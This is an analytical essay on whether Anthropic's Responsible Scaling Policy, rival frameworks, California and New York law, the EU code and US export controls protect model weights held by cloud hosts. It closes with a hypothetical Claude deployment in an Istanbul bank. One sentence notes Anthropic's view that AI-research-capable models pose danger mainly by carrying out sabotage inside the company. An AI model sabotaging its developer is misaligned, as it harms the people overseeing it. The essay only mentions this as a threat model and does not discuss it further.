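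In the policy, Anthropic also promised to delete the weights if it could not meet the Security Standard, even with temporary measures. It could delete the copies on its own machines, but the promise applied to copies on Bedrock too, and Anthropic would have depended on AWS to delete those.

Models at ASL-2 had less protection on partner clouds. For these models, Anthropic required regular reviews of its suppliers' security and strict control over copies "on company networks", which most naturally means Anthropic's own networks.

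The May 2025 version also narrowed the list of thieves the Security Standard had to stop by excluding "sophisticated" insiders, meaning those who have lasting access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. The dispute over whether Anthropic was meeting its own commitments was partly about how many people at the cloud companies fit this definition.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the exclusion, which remain in the changelog of its current policy. The first was that relatively few employees might be capable of stealing a model, so they did not significantly affect the risk. This reason gets weaker as hosts add their own administrators, unless the hardware actually keeps those administrators away from the weights. The second was that the biological danger came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which a universal jailbreak was more likely to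 cause than a theft. A jailbreak may be the more likely cause, but a thief who published the weights would also give large numbers of people an unguarded model, and Anthropic could fix a jailbreak much more easily than it could recall the file. The third was that the danger from models that could do an entry-level AI researcher's job generally depended on the models themselves carrying out sabotage inside the company, not on theft.

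### Anthropic's policy since the rewrite

Anthropic's rewritten policy took effect on 24 February 2026. Anthropic explained that it had built the old policy on promises to introduce stricter safeguards if a model reached a certain level of ability. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its competitors do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic does not promise to carry out the industry-wide measures on its own.

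The 8 July version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has no clause on third-party environments, but it still covers a partner's copy indirectly in three ways.

First, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections for models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. These protections include classifiers, access controls for trusted users and "a number of noteworthy security controls", though Anthropic says the specifics may change. A reader could reasonably argue that the 2025 protections were meant to work on partner clouds, so weakening them there would break the promise. The old clause made this argument unnecessary.

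Second, as in the 2025 version, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews major contracts, including deployment partnerships, for consistency with the policy. This may be the most useful of the three duties, because a contract can require a host to do things that Anthropic's policy cannot. But the policy the officer checks contracts against no longer mentions hosts.

Third, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. The report has to cover all of Anthropic's publicly deployed models and describe each one's safeguards, with some discussion of how well they work. Claude on Bedrock and Claude in an AI Factory are both publicly deployed. Since Amazon's and Google's clouds brought in almost half of Anthropic's revenue in 2025, a report that described only Anthropic's own servers would leave out a great deal.

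Readers may still not learn much about hosts this way. Anthropic's policy lets it remove information from the public version to meet contractual obligations to third parties or to protect public safety, and details of a partner's security could qualify on both grounds. Anthropic must disclose that each redaction exists. Outside reviewers see a nearly complete version, but the policy requires such a review only when a model has crossed Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research and the redactions are also too heavy for a reader to judge the conclusions. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that oversees Anthropic, can also request a review.

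The industry-wide recommendations would require much more of hosts. Anthropic thinks developers will likely need security roughly at RAND's SL4 for models that could help a well-resourced team develop novel biological weapons or that could automate AI research. RAND doubted that standard cloud services could provide this. If Anthropic followed its recommendation, it might have to withdraw such a model from ordinary Bedrock regions or persuade AWS to build considerably stronger security. It says it cannot commit to this level of security alone, because less careful developers might overtake one that held back.

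In its recommendations for models that automate AI research, Anthropic suggests that companies under a credible industry-wide safety regime need not treat each other as threats to their weights. This bears directly on Google, which hosts Claude and competes with it. The 2025 policy made no such exception for corporate espionage. The exception makes sense if the danger is a reckless company with a stolen model, but it doesn't protect Anthropic from a responsible competitor that wants to use a stolen model to save itself some research.

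GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI policy, gave the rewrite a mixed review in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. It preferred honesty about constraints to promises that a company will not keep, and it valued the new reports, but noted that they still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to report about itself. Both points apply to the missing clause. A promise about machines that Anthropic cannot access was always going to be difficult to keep, and outsiders could never check it. But under that clause, Anthropic's staff were supposed to ask about every partner's environment before relying on it.

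### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, revised in April 2025, and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, revised that September, are the nearest equivalents. Both tie stronger security to more capable models. If the security is meant to prevent theft, it arguably should cover every copy, since a thief gets the same file from a host as from the developer. But this is an inference from the rules' purpose, and a company under commercial pressure could read its framework more narrowly.

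Google DeepMind states its security recommendations in terms of RAND's levels. This helps a little, because those levels include requirements for hosts, such as SL3's rule against third-party services with access to the weights. The rule matters less often for Google than for Anthropic or OpenAI, because Google runs Gemini mostly on its own cloud. Google's hard cases are the servers in customers' buildings.

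### California, New York and the European Union

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier AI Act, took effect on 1 January 2026. It requires developers to publish a framework describing how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) called the law the first of its kind in the United States. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it noted that companies would face fines for breaking the commitments in their frameworks.

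A promise in Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework has more force than one in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which is separate and voluntary. Anthropic wrote when it published the framework that it covers, among other things, how the company protects model weights. California can hold a developer to a standard of security at its hosts if the developer commits to one in its framework, but the law gives the state much less to enforce if the developer commits only to protecting its own systems.

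SB 53 requires large developers to address the security of "unreleased" model weights. The word is ambiguous for a closed model such as Claude Opus, which Anthropic has released as a product without releasing its weights. If "unreleased" describes the weights, the duty covers the copy on Bedrock for as long as Anthropic keeps them private. If it describes the model, the duty ends at launch, just as copies go out to hosts. The first reading makes more sense, because a closed model's weights are still worth stealing after launch, while nobody needs to steal weights that the developer has published.

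Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to the state within 15 days. According to a California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill, these include theft of a frontier model's weights and unauthorised access or changes to them. But such an event counts only if it results in death or bodily injury. If an administrator at a cloud company copied a frontier model onto a drive and sold it, this part of the law would not require a report until someone was hurt as a result, although the first days after a theft may be the best time to look for the drive.

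These duties belong to the company that trained the model. Amazon does not take them on by storing Claude, though it would have duties for any frontier model it trained itself. This is a reasonable way to divide responsibility, because otherwise each host would have to assess the risks of a model it knows less well than the developer does. The drawback is that the developer has to report break-ins that it may be late to learn about. AWS would see the signs of a break-in on Bedrock, and Anthropic would depend on AWS to tell it. A contract can require the host to do so, as Mistral's does for customers who hold its weights, but the reporting deadline is not much use if the host doesn't tell the developer.

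New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, also puts its duties on large developers. It gives them 72 hours to report a safety incident, so a developer with outside hosts will need them to report incidents to it quickly. A contract that gives the host a week to do so would fit California's deadline but not New York's.

Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's security chapter also concerns unreleased weights, with the same ambiguity, and again the developer makes the commitment. A cloud company that only hosts another company's model does not sign the code for that model.

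### Export controls

Unlike the other rules, export law can restrict where a copy is held. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required a licence to send the weights of the most powerful closed models to much of the world. The rule set looser terms for a group of close allies. It did not cover published weights, so open models, including those from Chinese developers, could have been sent anywhere without a licence.

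The export rule also created an approved status for cloud companies. A company that met its security and reporting conditions could build large data centres in many countries outside the allied group without seeking a separate licence for each shipment of chips. This was unusual because it put security conditions on the host. A careless host could have lost its approved status, whereas under California's law it would break no duty to the state about Claude.

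Critics objected that the rule would burden American companies and push other countries towards Chinese suppliers. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, two days before most companies would have had to comply.

The government can still act against a particular model, as it did with Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026. That order restricted who could use the models, whereas the January 2025 rule would have restricted the countries where model weights could be held. For example, an American engineer in Ankara could use a model there without breaching the June order, but sending the weights to Ankara could have breached the earlier rule.

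### Claude in a Turkish bank

Suppose a bank in Istanbul orders an AI Factory and AWS installs Claude Opus in it. Akbank has shown interest in something like this. The bank owns the building, AWS runs the machines and Anthropic made the model.

Under its 2025 policy, Anthropic would have had to document how Opus met both ASL-3 standards in the bank's environment, including who could enter the server room and who would notice if the bank's staff misused the model. Under the current policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer reviews Anthropic's contract with AWS. That contract probably sets conditions for AI Factories in general, so whether anyone at Anthropic considers this particular building depends on what the two companies agreed.

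If a technician at the bank stole the weights, AWS would probably discover it first. Anthropic would have to tell California only once the theft had led to a death or an injury, and neither AWS nor the bank would have to tell the state at all. The EU's code may also be relevant. Turkey is outside the EU, but Anthropic sells the same model in the EU, and weights stolen in Istanbul would work just as well in Paris. If the code's commitment applies to the weights wherever they are held, it should cover the Turkish copy.

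The January 2025 export rule would have mattered most. Turkey was not in the group of close allies, so someone would have needed permission to put the weights in Istanbul. AWS might have relied on an approved status, but it is less clear that this status would have covered a room in a customer's building. The rule is no longer in force, which removes this particular obstacle.

An order like the one in June 2026 would still affect the bank, but it would not by itself require AWS to remove the weights. The bank could then have a copy of Claude in its own data centre that almost none of its staff were allowed to use.
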